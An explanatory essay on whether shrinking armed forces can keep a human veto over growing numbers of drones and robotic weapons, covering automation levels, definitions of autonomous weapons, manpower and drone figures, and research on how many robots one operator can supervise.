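# Can a shrinking human force keep a veto over robotic weapons that outnumber it, and will AI progress speed up military autonomy?

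## What is a human veto over weapons?

A human veto over a weapon is a person's power to stop a use of force that a machine has proposed or begun. Armed forces are buying large numbers of drones and other robotic weapons, and many forces struggle to recruit people, so each remaining person may have to be responsible for more machines.

A supervisor might be responsible for twelve armed drones over a stretch of road. The software on one drone matches a truck to a stored profile of a military vehicle and proposes it as a target. Her screen shows a picture, a location and a fifteen-second countdown. She is watching another drone's video, and by the time she finds the right picture, nine seconds remain and the truck could be carrying ammunition or vegetables.

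Her position depends on what the drone does if the clock reaches zero before she responds. Under *consent control*, it strikes only if she has approved. Under *veto control*, it strikes unless she has stopped it. The drone, the screen and the supervisor may be the same in both cases. Both arrangements give her a veto in the broad sense, but only veto control requires her to act before the deadline to prevent a strike.

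Operators often fail to respond to a nomination (a target that a machine puts forward for attack) because they get distracted or the radio link fails. They may also miss one when two arrive at once. Under consent control, the force then loses the chance to hit the target, while under veto control the weapon strikes a target that nobody has judged. Consent control is not always safer, though, because a missed response can kill a ship's crew if the target is an incoming missile.

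The distinction is older than armed drones. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) examined how an operator and a computer should divide the work of controlling undersea vehicles remotely. It set out ten levels of automation, which later writers usually condense. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of air traffic control, printed a short version credited to a 1987 publication by Sheridan. The short version omits what happens if the person does nothing, but this is easy to infer.

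| Level | The computer's part | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Nothing happens |
| 2–4 | Offers every option (2), a few (3) or one (4) | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The computer acts |
| 7–9 | Acts, then informs the person always (7), on request (8) or if it so decides (9) | The computer acts |
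| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | The computer acts |

Consent control is level 5 on the scale and veto control is level 6. If the operator stays silent, the weapon does not act under consent control but does act under veto control. A designer might move a weapon from one level to the other with a small change of software. From level 7 upwards, the operator has no veto over the action. The National Research Council explains that at level 7 the operator learns what the machine has done but cannot influence the decision.

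In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman calls the automation scale "mind-limiting" because it has only one dimension, on which more automation always means less human control. He treats the two as separate and wants designers to seek a high degree of both. An example would be a drone that flies and searches a road by itself, then waits for approval. He also recounts an earlier refinement of the scale that split automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This split helps to locate a weakness in consent control, because a supervisor may choose the action while relying entirely on information that software acquired and analysed.

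The National Research Council also took a distinction between autonomy and authority from the researchers Sarter and Woods. An autonomous system carries out many operations after an initial instruction. A system has authority to the extent that its operator cannot override it. On the Airbus 320, software keeps the aircraft within set flight limits, and pilots can exceed them only by switching off certain flight computers. On the MD-11 and the Boeing 777, pilots can override the limits. Whether a person has a veto over a weapon depends on the weapon's authority, so a person may still be able to stop a weapon that finds and attacks targets by itself.

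### The loop and the autonomous weapon

Military writers usually describe these kinds of control in terms of a "loop", the cycle in which a force finds a target, decides to attack it and fires. A person *in the loop* has consent control, a person *on the loop* has veto control, and a person *out of the loop* cannot stop the weapon once it is active.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in US Defense Department policy. That was before the department revised its policy in 2023.

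One weapon can also occupy several positions. Singer's essay *In the Loop?* (2009), based on his research into military robots, describes the four modes of Aegis, the computer system that has defended US Navy ships against missiles and aircraft since the 1980s. In semi-automatic mode, people work with the system to judge when to shoot and at what. In "automatic special" mode, they set priorities, such as bombers before fighters, and the computer decides how to carry them out. In automatic mode, the operators receive the data but the system works without them. In casualty mode, the system does whatever it calculates will keep the ship from being hit. The crew can override Aegis in all four modes. Whether Aegis has a human in the loop therefore depends on which mode the crew has selected.

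An *autonomous weapon* is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This closely follows the US definition in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in US forces. The directive explicitly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the department had dropped "human" before "operator" from its 2012 wording, but the directive defines an operator as a person, so the change does not seem to affect the meaning.

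A human may or may not be able to veto the actions of a weapon described as autonomous. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs US legislators, notes that this concept of autonomy is also called "human out of the loop". That name is only partly accurate, because a supervisor who can override the weapon is on the loop.

The Department of Defense distinguishes these weapons from *semi-autonomous* ones, which are meant to engage only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. So an operator who sends a missile against the four tanks on a certain hill is using a semi-autonomous weapon, even if software steers the missile all the way to them. If the operator instead sends the missile to look for any tank of a certain model, the weapon is autonomous.

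The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, draws much the same line using a different test. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) classes a weapon as autonomous if sensor readings trigger the force when they match a generalised "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle. The user therefore cannot know in advance what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where.

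The two definitions differ most clearly on mines. The ICRC counts even a decades-old mine as an unsophisticated autonomous weapon, because pressure or movement sets it off and nobody chooses the victim. The Department of Defense excludes mines from its directive. Neither definition depends on how advanced the technology is. Under the ICRC's definition, a drone that uses modern AI is not autonomous if a person chooses each target.

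The ICRC's definition also excludes weapons that use autonomy only to navigate or to lock on to a pre-defined target, and software that only helps people decide. These exclusions are reasonable for a legal definition, but a study of the veto has to cover people who use such software too. An officer who spends a shift approving targets from a computer's list may have as weak a veto as someone who supervises an autonomous weapon.

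Most autonomous weapons in use today allow a human veto. According to the ICRC, an operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene, and armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars or warships, mostly where no civilians are present. The ICRC also warns that these constraints are loosening. The Congressional Research Service notes that governments have yet to agree on a common definition of autonomous weapons, and the debate continues within the United States. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, July 2026) presents the lack of agreement on the term as a critical gap that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed.

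### Four points at which a person can say no

The supervisor with fifteen seconds holds a veto over a *single strike*. Her commander holds an earlier veto over the *mission*, and can use it by keeping the drones on the ground or by launching them under advance limits on the area, duration, type of target and number of strikes. The Department of Defense gives this mission veto considerable weight. It requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator. The ICRC wants commanders to assess beforehand whether every strike the weapon could make while active would be lawful, and considers this possible only under strict limits.

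A mission veto lets a person refuse a whole mission, but not a strike on one particular truck. If a school bus breaks down inside the permitted area an hour after launch, only someone who is watching can respond to it. *Operationalising human control*, an article on the military-affairs website Grounded Curiosity, argues more generally that human input at earlier stages cannot substitute for control while a weapon is in use, and that armed forces may therefore need to run autonomous weapons at human speed. The argument is strong wherever civilians can wander into the area. It is weaker for a ship defending itself against missiles over empty sea, where the scene is unlikely to change between the commander's judgement and the shot, and where operating at human speed might mean losing the ship.

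Officials can veto a weapon before any mission exists by declining to develop, buy or *field* it. In the United States, three senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. These officials have far more time than the supervisor, but they judge a design and its test results rather than a specific target such as the truck.

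Finally, *members of the force* can refuse. A pilot may decline to bomb, or a ground crew may decline to load the aircraft. This veto exists because an operation needs many people's cooperation, and it lasts only as long as that is true. Engineers do not build it into a system, and commanders rarely welcome it.

A force may keep one of these vetoes and lose another. Suppose officials test a drone thoroughly and approve it, and a commander then sends it, under tight limits of area and time, into a valley where jamming cuts its radio link. People have exercised both the fielding veto and the mission veto, but nobody can stop an individual strike. Alternatively, an operator might approve every shot by hand, using a weapon that no senior official ever examined. A government's promise that people will stay in control is therefore unclear unless it specifies at which of the four points.

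### A veto that people did not use

People may also hold a veto without using it. Singer argued in 2009 that talk of humans in the loop already overstated their control. His examples were a US warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and US Patriot missile batteries that shot down two allied aircraft in 2003. In both cases, he wrote, the human power in the loop "was actually only veto power", and military personnel were unwilling to use even that against a computer whose judgement was quicker and, they believed, better.

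His choice of words seems odd at first. The warship's Aegis system was in semi-automatic mode and the crew had to authorise the shot, so they formally had consent control. But on Singer's account, they trusted the computer's classification over the data in front of them, and nobody was willing to challenge it. If approval becomes the expected response, only an active objection prevents the strike, so habit can turn consent control into veto control without any change to the software.

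Two accidents are thin evidence for a general rule. Singer picked cases that ended badly, and he does not count how often crews rightly overrode the machine. The Patriot crews also had only a few seconds, so lack of time may explain their conduct as well as unwillingness does. Still, a person can hold a formal veto and fail to use it, which a diagram of the loop does not show.

Singer expected the strain to grow, because robots save personnel only if one operator can supervise several of them. He quoted Thomas Adams, a retired US Army colonel, who thought coming weapons would be "too fast, too small, too numerous" for people to direct. Adams's forecast raises two separate questions. Can a shrinking human force keep a veto over robotic weapons that outnumber it? And will progress in AI speed up military autonomy?

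The two questions are linked because better AI may raise both the number of machines and the speed of their decisions. A supervisor can take on more drones if each needs less steering, and a drone that recognises targets faster nominates more of them per hour. If the number of drones doubles and each nominates twice as fast, the supervisor has a quarter of the time for each nomination. Once she cannot keep up, her slowness becomes an argument for letting the machines act without her, which raises the demand for AI that can do so. But better software might also reduce her workload by discarding mistaken nominations before they reach her.

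## Are armies shrinking while their machines multiply?

Some armies are shrinking, others have stopped shrinking, and several plan to grow. The number of military drones is growing much faster than any of these armies is changing in size. But most published figures are for drone production, which is a poor guide to how many machines a supervisor has to watch.

### Which forces are shrinking?

The clearest declines are in South Korea and Japan, where low birth rates are the main cause. South Korea's active force fell to about 450,000 troops, years earlier than planners had forecast (Yi, 2026, *What Lee Jae Myung's selective enlistment plan means for Korea's shrinking military*). One institute projects fewer than 400,000 in 2038. The defence ministry counted 332,000 men eligible for service in 2019 and expects 120,000 in 2043, according to The Korea Herald's *Defense Ministry seeks to fill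 60% of ranks with career soldiers*.

Both falling births and shorter service could shrink South Korea's conscript force, because its size equals the number of men who join each year multiplied by the years they serve. If all 120,000 men eligible in 2043 served 18 months, as most army conscripts do now, the country would have 180,000 conscripts, against roughly 270,000 today. The real number would be lower, because some men fail the medical or do other kinds of service. President Lee Jae Myung's proposal to shorten ordinary service to ten months would reduce the maximum from 180,000 to 100,000, though he also wants more long-serving professionals.

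Japan's Self-Defense Forces had 217,701 people for 247,154 posts at the end of March 2026. The defence ministry expects 180,000 people in fiscal 2035 and 130,000 in 2045 if the trend continues, according to UA.News' *Japan boosts military personnel support amid staffing shortage*, which relayed a Japan Times report. The share of posts filled has fallen to 88.1%, from 94.1% at the end of fiscal 2020 (The Japan News, *Japan’s Defense Ministry to Extend Reemployment Support for SDF Personnel*, 2026). Miele (2026), in *II "nuovo" Giappone ha grandi ambizioni militari. Ma mancano i soldati*, attributes the shortage to a drop of about 40% in the population aged 18 to 26 since the mid-1990s and to strong competition from civilian employers for those who remain. Recruitment rose by 1,453 to 11,177 in fiscal 2025, but not enough to stop the decline.

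The ministry now plans to cut the authorised strength of the ground force by 10,000, to 139,000, over ten years, according to *Japan to Cut GSDF Personnel by 10,000 in 10 Years* (2026), a Jiji Press report. The plan would abolish posts that are already empty. The ground force had filled only 86.5% of its posts in March 2026, so about 129,000 people were serving in it, which would leave about 10,000 vacancies even after the cut.

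Britain's armed forces shrank because of problems with recruitment and retention, but the decline has paused. They had 182,980 people on 1 July 2026, 2,210 more than a year earlier but 3,000 fewer than in July 2023, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Quarterly service personnel statistics* (2026). More people have been joining the regular forces than leaving them since late 2025. The UK government's *military recruitment and retention continues to improve* (2026) attributes the earlier decline to 14 years of missed recruitment targets and the recovery to pay rises, among other measures. The government has an obvious interest in that explanation.

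As Ferguson pointed out in *Ghost in the Machine*, the United States had 1.28 million people on active duty in 2024, its smallest active force since 1940. The services had missed their 2023 recruiting goals by a combined 41,000 people. The army met its 2024 goal, but only after lowering it from 65,000 to 55,000. Recruiting has since recovered. The army reached its 2025 goal of 61,000 recruits months early, and Congress authorised a slightly larger active force of about 1.3 million for fiscal 2026.

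Ukraine differs because its force is both very large and short of people. President Volodymyr Zelensky put it at 880,000 in January 2025, several times its pre-war size, but Ukraine publishes no regular count. Casualties, desertion and trouble mobilising replacements have left many infantry units under strength. *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026) described the shortages as mounting after nearly four years of full-scale war.

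Several other countries plan to expand:

- *Poland* passed a defence law in 2022 with a goal of 300,000 soldiers, about double its force at the time.
- *Germany* passed a military service law in December 2025 that aims to raise the active force from about 184,000 to about 260,000 by 2035.
- *Russia* raised its authorised number of active service members to 1.5 million in September 2024.

A country can miss these targets. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, claimed in May 2026 that his drone units had put more Russian soldiers out of action than Russia had mobilised in each of the past five months. If he was right, Russia may struggle to enlarge its force at all. But the targets show that a country with few births doesn't always plan to shrink its force. Twenty years ago, when many of today's recruits were born, Poland's birth rate was about as low as Japan's. Threat, pay and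 conscription also affect how many people a force can get.

### Drones made, stored and in the air

Published drone figures mix up three counts: how many drones a country makes in a year, how many its forces have in stock, and how many are active at one time. Only active drones add to a supervisor's workload, because drones in storage send no video and nominate no targets. Many attack drones destroy themselves on their first mission, so a force can use up a million in a year without ever having more than a few hundred in the air.

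Estimates of Ukrainian drone production vary widely. Independent analysts put it at about 4 million aerial and naval drones in 2025 and 5 to 6 million in 2026, according to TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque*. Online.ua's *Ukraine plans to produce over 7 million drones in 2026* reported a deputy defence minister's plan for more than 7 million that year. By July, Zelensky claimed 10 million a year and a target of 20 million, according to *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026). In November, the soldier and former legislator Yegor Firsov spoke of 8 to 9 million *first-person-view (FPV) drones* alone, according to UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). These are small drones, mostly used for attack, which a pilot flies through a live video feed. Because the figures cover different types of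 drone and mix plans with claims about current output, they show only that production has risen sharply.

Procurement figures can be mistaken for production figures. The ministry figures behind the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) are for purchases. The ministry's procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many. Factory output may not have risen by the same factor, since the agency may have bought drones that military units or donors would otherwise have bought.

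The evidence on Russia is weaker because most of it comes from Ukrainian officials. *Russia is rapidly ramping up production of FPV drones* reports Syrskyi's statement that Russia planned to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026. Yet TechRadar cites Ukrainian intelligence assessments that Russia makes only 1.2 to 1.8 million drones of all kinds a year. Part of the gap may exist because the first figure is a plan and the second an estimate of output, but neither is firm enough to rely on heavily.

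In January 2026, Syrskyi put Russia's output of long-range Shahed-type attack drones at 404 a day, according to Mesazhi's *Kievi*. This is the best indication of Russia's output at the end of 2025, and is equivalent to about 147,000 a year. *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence later put Russia's drone order for 2026 at more than 100,000. The agency called the order a bet on exhausting Ukraine's air defences, so it is probably for long-range drones too.

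Armed forces rarely publish how many uncrewed systems they have. South Korea plans to expand its drone and uncrewed aircraft capabilities about thirtyfold by 2040, but its defense ministry has not disclosed the current or final number, according to the Korean-language report *병역자원 33만→12만…드론·로봇·AI로 바뀌는 전장* (Song, 2026). The ministry has a more specific goal of more than 20,000 cheap, expendable drones by 2030. That is a large stock for a peacetime army, though Ukraine would make as many in about a day if it met its 2026 plan.

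No force publishes the number of drones it has in the air either, but we can estimate it in the same way as the number of conscripts, by multiplying the launch rate by the average length of a flight. Syrskyi reported nearly 357,000 combat missions by Ukrainian unmanned aircraft in April 2026, about 11,900 a day or 500 an hour. FPV drones usually fly for less than half an hour and some reconnaissance drones for several hours. If the average flight lasted one hour, about 500 aircraft were in the air at a time, on average, along a front of more than 1,000 kilometres. If it lasted three hours, there were about 1,500. Both figures are far smaller than planned production of more than half a million drones a month.

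A force's stock of drones limits how many it can launch, but it could launch many more than it does now if each flight needed fewer people. Developers have demonstrated one soldier commanding many drones. If that works in combat, the number in the air could rise quickly without any increase in production.

### More people than drones

An FPV drone today usually needs a crew of two to four people, depending on the unit and mission. A pilot flies it, a navigator follows the map and often the video from a second, reconnaissance drone, and a technician prepares the FPV drone and attaches the explosive. A fourth person may drive or stand guard. A unit short of people may have only a pilot and one helper.

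A hypothetical company of 60 people has 20 crews of three. Each crew launches an average of six drones a day and flies one at a time. The company keeps a two-week supply of drones, and at a busy moment 12 of its crews have one in the air.

| Count | Drones | Drones per member of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Received in a year | 43,800 | 730 |
| In stock | 1,680 | 28 |
| In the air at a busy moment | 12 | 0.2 |

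The company receives hundreds of drones a year for each of its people, but it has five people for every drone in the air. The machine-to-human ratio (the number of weapons active at one time for each person responsible for supervising them) is one to one if we count only the pilots who are flying. If the company's supply doubled while its crews kept the same routine, the first two rows of the table would double and the third would stay the same.

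Firsov described how brigade commanders use reconnaissance drones to follow enemy movements on screens at their command posts, so several people may be watching a single FPV strike. A strike is also easy to veto while the pilot is steering by hand, because the drone's only target is the one the pilot flies it towards.

Long-range drones are the main exception. Russia launches Shahed-type drones in waves of hundreds. Most fly to targets that people chose and entered as coordinates beforehand, and often nobody watches them arrive. They do not each need a pilot, so one launch team can have many in flight. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, wrote in Salon that some of these drones now carry a seeker that guides the last part of the flight. She also thought that drones with any autonomous functions were only a small percentage of the millions both sides had used,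 though no reliable count exists.

Ground robots have multiplied even faster than drones, though from a much lower base. Ukrainian forces completed 7,511 missions with them in January 2026 and 31,398 in October, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). *Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026) reports that by late August the defence ministry had signed contracts for more than 22,000 robots in 2026, almost twice as many as in all of 2025. The ministry's figure is safer to use than the higher one in News Anyway's *Ukraine Ground Robots Build Operational Endurance as Mission Count Surges* (2026), which gives 25,000 for the first half of the year alone and a presidential target of 50,000 by December.

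Ground robots carried out about 1,000 missions a day in October. If each mission took four hours, fewer than 200 robots were working at any one time on average. Most were carrying supplies, which involves no decision to use force, so the growth in ground robots has so far added much less work for the people who hold the veto than one would expect from the mission totals.

Russia uses ground robots too, but counts of its losses conflict. *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) claimed that Ukrainian drones had struck more than 3,000 by mid-September 2026. By late November, the claim for the year was over 4,000. But *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) noted that the Ukrainian General Staff's separate tally for the whole war was 3,213. Losses over eleven months can't exceed losses over the whole war, so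 the two figures are not comparable. One may include damaged robots or count the same robot twice.

Armed robots also still depend on people. Kirichenko describes a Ukrainian ground robot with a machine gun that, by the army's account, held a position for 45 days with no soldier beside it. Soldiers controlled it remotely, and it needed maintenance and ammunition every 48 hours.

### Will robots make up a third of the force?

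In July 2024 Mark Milley, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted that robots and other smart machines would make up as much as a third of the US military within 10 to 15 years. He said the number of human troops "will probably be reduced", according to Axios' *One-third of U.S. military could be robotic, Milley predicts*.

It is unclear how to measure whether a force is one-third robotic. If each robot counts the same as a soldier, a force of 1.28 million people would need 640,000 robots. The United States could reach that number by storing cheap FPV drones in warehouses, without changing how its soldiers fight. If only machines in active use count, even Ukraine is far from one-third.

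Similar forecasts, several of which Ferguson lists, have a mixed record at best. In 2014 the US general Robert Cone suggested that robots could replace a quarter of American troops by 2030. In 2017 the British analyst John Bassett expected the US military to have more combat robots than soldiers by 2025, which did not happen. In 2020 Nick Carter, then head of Britain's armed forces, thought a quarter of British troops could be robots within a decade.

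Ferguson doubts that machines can replace large numbers of people. He argues that when evenly matched states fight for survival, each side escalates until only masses of people can decide the war. His precedent is the 1950s, when the United States relied on nuclear weapons to make up for a smaller army, then found them useless in small wars. Ukraine's experience partly supports him, since the country has millions of drones and still needs more infantry. But he was writing in 2025, before ground robots took over so much of the supply work. Syrskyi says they now handle more than 60% of supply transport to Ukrainian troops.

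Official American, German and Polish plans do not fit Milley's expectation of fewer troops, but Japan's defence ministry wants to use drones and AI to reduce the number of people it needs. In Ukraine, the Third Army Corps announced plans to withdraw a third of its infantry units' personnel from the front and replace some of them with robots, according to Новини.LIVE's *Сырский*. The fraction matches Milley's, but soldiers withdrawn from the front may remain in the army.

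South Korea's plans come closest to his forecast. Besides the thirtyfold growth in drones, the ministry wants to cut total defence personnel from about 560,000 to about 500,000 by 2040. Those totals include civilians and standing reservists, so they are not comparable with the 450,000 on active duty. Song cautions that the new systems will need pilots, mechanics, data analysts and people to protect the networks, so some jobs will move rather than disappear.

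About 22,000 South Korean soldiers guard the line of outposts along the border with North Korea, and Defence Minister Ahn Gyu-back wants to reduce them to about 6,000 by around 2040 if trials go well. Soldiers now watch the fence continuously. Under the plan, AI would look for anything unusual and mobile troops would respond. A soldier could still dismiss a false alarm, but with far fewer people watching the fence, the force would depend on the software to detect intruders.

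## How many machines can one person supervise?

A small experiment with simulated robots suggests that one person can supervise roughly four to six robots when each needs individual attention. In a US military exercise, one person commanded about a hundred robots by giving orders to groups of them. A veto over individual strikes depends on how many attacks a person can judge, which neither figure measures.

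### How fan-out works

*Fan-out* is the number of robots that one person can keep working effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculated it from two durations. The *neglect time* (NT) is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. The *interaction time* (IT) is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again.

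Suppose a drone can search a road alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention. While it searches, its operator can attend to four other drones for 30 seconds each, and she returns to the first just as it needs her. She can therefore run five drones:

fan-out = NT/IT + 1 = 120/30 + 1 = 5

We can check this against her time. Each drone takes up 30 of every 150 seconds, or a fifth of her time, so five drones take up all of it.

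This is a best case, because the drones need her one after another and never at the same moment. If all five reached the end of their roads together, the last would wait two minutes for her. She might also fail to notice that a drone had stopped. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan allowed for such delays in 2003 by adding the average *waiting time* (WT) to the interaction time. If each drone waits 30 seconds, her fan-out falls from five to three:

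fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1 = 120/(30 + 30) + 1 = 3

The correction is crude because it treats all waiting as a loss of the operator's time. An operator who is helping one drone while another waits is still doing useful work.

Designers can raise fan-out by lengthening the neglect time or shortening the interaction time, but Olsen and Goodrich warned that changing either one may not bring a real improvement. Slowing a robot down means it needs attention less often, but it gets no more done. A cleverer robot might work alone for longer but need such elaborate instructions that the operator saves no time.

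They also expected each interaction to take longer as the number of robots grew, because the operator has to choose which robot to help and then work out what is happening around it. They thought the second step probably limited fan-out the most, however capable the robots were. Software can choose the robot for the operator, but it may choose badly. They gave the example of a security guard whose screen shows whichever camera has detected the most movement, which in a storm would be a camera pointed at trees.

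### Where performance fell

*Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) tested both formulas on 12 people, most of them students. Each participant had eight minutes to remove as many objects as possible from an unfamiliar maze, using two, four, six or eight simulated robots. When a robot reached an object, the participant had to find a city on a map of the United States before the robot could pick the object up. This search stood in for identifying something in a robot's video. The score was the number of objects removed minus the number of robots still in the maze when time ran out.

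Teams of two robots removed just under eight objects on average. Bigger teams removed more, but the gain stopped at six robots, and participants lost more robots with six or eight than with two or four. Crandall and Cummings concluded that the true fan-out lay between four and six.

They also measured how long the robots spent working, receiving attention and waiting. The last three columns of this table are calculated from those times.

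| Robots | Interaction time (s) | Neglect time (s) | Waiting time (s) | Share of time spent waiting | Fan-out without waiting | Fan-out with waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.2 | 22.3 | 8.7 | 18% | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 16.9 | 36.6 | 26.9 | 33% | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 15.8 | 44.7 | 45.0 | 43% | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 15.7 | 52.2 | 67.6 | 50% | 4.3 | 1.6 |

In the largest teams, each robot spent half its time waiting for the participant. Contrary to what Olsen and Goodrich had expected, the interactions became slightly shorter, so the limit came from robots waiting in the queue and robots that participants had overlooked.

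Neither formula predicted the result well. The simple one gave between about two and four robots, depending on which team supplied the measurements. The one that includes waiting time was more consistent, but it gave fewer than two. A third method, in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005), also accounts for how well the robots perform, and it was not reliable either. The formulas explain why a limit exists, but a force should not use them to decide how many drones to give each operator.

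Participants who found cities faster tended to score higher, which suggests that recognising things held them back at least as much as steering robots did. Crandall and Cummings suggested automated target recognition as an aid. On a weapon, such an aid would save time by handing part of the judgement to software, which operators may trust too much.

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) also found, in a simulation of multiple drones, that accounting for waiting cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of what was going on. "Management by exception", another name for veto control, should have removed most of the delays that had other causes, but the predicted number was still 36% lower than it would have been without waiting.

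Those figures understate the problem for weapons under veto control. A robot in a maze only loses time while it waits for its operator, but an armed drone would go ahead with a strike unless its operator vetoed it. An operator could therefore keep many drones busy and still miss a strike she should have stopped.

These experiments also made supervision harder than it needs to be in one respect. Crandall and Cummings (2007) explain in a companion paper that they assumed the robots worked on independent tasks, so the operator had to deal with each one separately. If robots coordinate with one another, an operator can give one order to a whole group.

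### One commander and a hundred robots

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, tried this in two field programmes. The first, Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE), developed software that let military drones cooperate with little human direction. DARPA reported that in a 2018 test in Arizona, a human mission commander gave objectives to up to six real drones and 24 simulated ones, which then searched for and engaged targets together, including in scenarios where they lost communications. One person could assign objectives to up to 30 aircraft, but could not have vetoed a strike by any drone that had lost its link.

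The second programme, OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), concerned teams of up to 250 small air and ground robots fighting in cities. Julie Adams, a robotics researcher who worked on it, told IEEE Spectrum that in older experiments, including her own early work, a person's workload had risen with the number of ground robots, and performance had often suffered. She said those robots had to deal with kerbs and other barriers, which aircraft often avoid.

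OFFSET held its final exercise in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, on a US Army training site for urban combat. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of the people commanding one team's robots there and concluded that one person can supervise such a swarm.

The robots were small commercial drones and wheeled vehicles costing about $750 to $3,900 each. The commander stood in a room out of sight of them and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the site. The team had written a mission plan beforehand, and the commander triggered it phase by phase. For anything outside the plan, the commander chose a "tactic", such as inspecting the outside of a building. Software could then pick suitable robots nearby, and each robot found its own route. The commander once issued a single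 tactic meant for nearly 60 robots.

This arrangement changes the fan-out calculation because an operator who gives one order to 20 drones spends one interaction time on all of them rather than 20. Suppose the drones in the earlier example worked in groups of 20, and each group could go 120 seconds without attention and then needed 30 seconds of it. One person could run five groups, or 100 drones. The number of drones would matter much less than the number of groups and how often something went wrong in them.

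Adams and colleagues collected workload data over 12 shifts, four of them with only simulated robots. Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and the surrounding noise. Every five seconds an algorithm used these to estimate workload on a scale from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. Only 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates reached that level (3.1%, although the paper prints 3.2%).

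Overload was more common under pressure. On the day senior visitors came to watch, the team had 91 real robots ready and tried to keep as many moving as possible. The commander was overloaded in 16% of the estimates from the first 35 minutes. Robots blocked one another near the launch area, and the commander stepped in early to get them moving. Over the whole shift, the commander deployed 103 different robots, including some of the 30 simulated ones the team added later. Far fewer were probably active at once, because the drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes and simulated enemies disabled many robots soon after launch.

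The longest overload, just over four minutes, came the next day, while the commander was struggling to send orders to about 30 simulated robots over a faulty network. When the commanders could not trust the software to choose robots, they had to choose them one by one, which they found tiring. On another occasion, position reports arrived at least half a minute late, and one commander recalled, "We were flying blind." So a software or network failure can leave one person unable to supervise the same number of robots. An enemy would try to cause such failures by jamming.

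### How far the result extends

Only two people served as commanders. Both had helped to develop the system, had been on the project for four years and used its interface for several hours a week, so a newly trained soldier might do worse. The commander also had help from other team members, who changed batteries, watched for safety problems and passed on instructions. For the last and largest deployment, with 140 real robots in the launch area, the team used two commanders.

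The workload estimates also lack a measurement of the commander's visual workload, which matters most for a veto, because the headset left no room for an eye tracker. Adams and colleagues instead used an average from a model of one person supervising a single drone. This average was the same for 30 robots as for 100, so the estimates could not show whether visual workload rose with the number of robots. One of the two commanders rated visual demands as the largest part of the workload.

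Even a perfect measure of workload would not show whether the commander made good decisions, because a supervisor who ignores most of the screen may be relaxed. Adams and colleagues report that the commanders carried out their missions, often in difficult conditions, which is evidence that one person can direct a large group. But the commanders rarely had to decide what the robots had found, because printed tags stood in for people and objects. A robot's camera read a tag, and software looked up whether it represented an enemy fighter, a non-combatant, a bomb or something else, then showed the commander the matching icon. Robots "neutralised" enemies over a short-range radio link.

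DARPA chose the tags so that the teams could concentrate on increasing the number of robots. Real people do not carry tags, and software that has to recognise people will make mistakes. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that such errors might add to the commander's workload, and they expect that even a few live video feeds would do so. In earlier exercises, the team found video of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor and the network could carry little data. Inside buildings, the robots had no connection.

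A supervisor needs this kind of video to check a target herself. The commander at Fort Campbell could direct a hundred robots partly because nobody asked for such video.

### Claims of 96 and 200 drones

In 2026, Chinese state television made larger claims, presenting one soldier as controlling more than 200 drones and one operator as controlling 96. Such broadcasts can show drones taking off and flying together, which is a real achievement if the footage is genuine. But they don't show how often the operator had to step in, how many drones failed, what would have happened under jamming, or whether anyone would have judged each target before an attack. Adams and colleagues published their workload data and described their breakdowns in detail, so outsiders can examine their claim much more closely than those on television.

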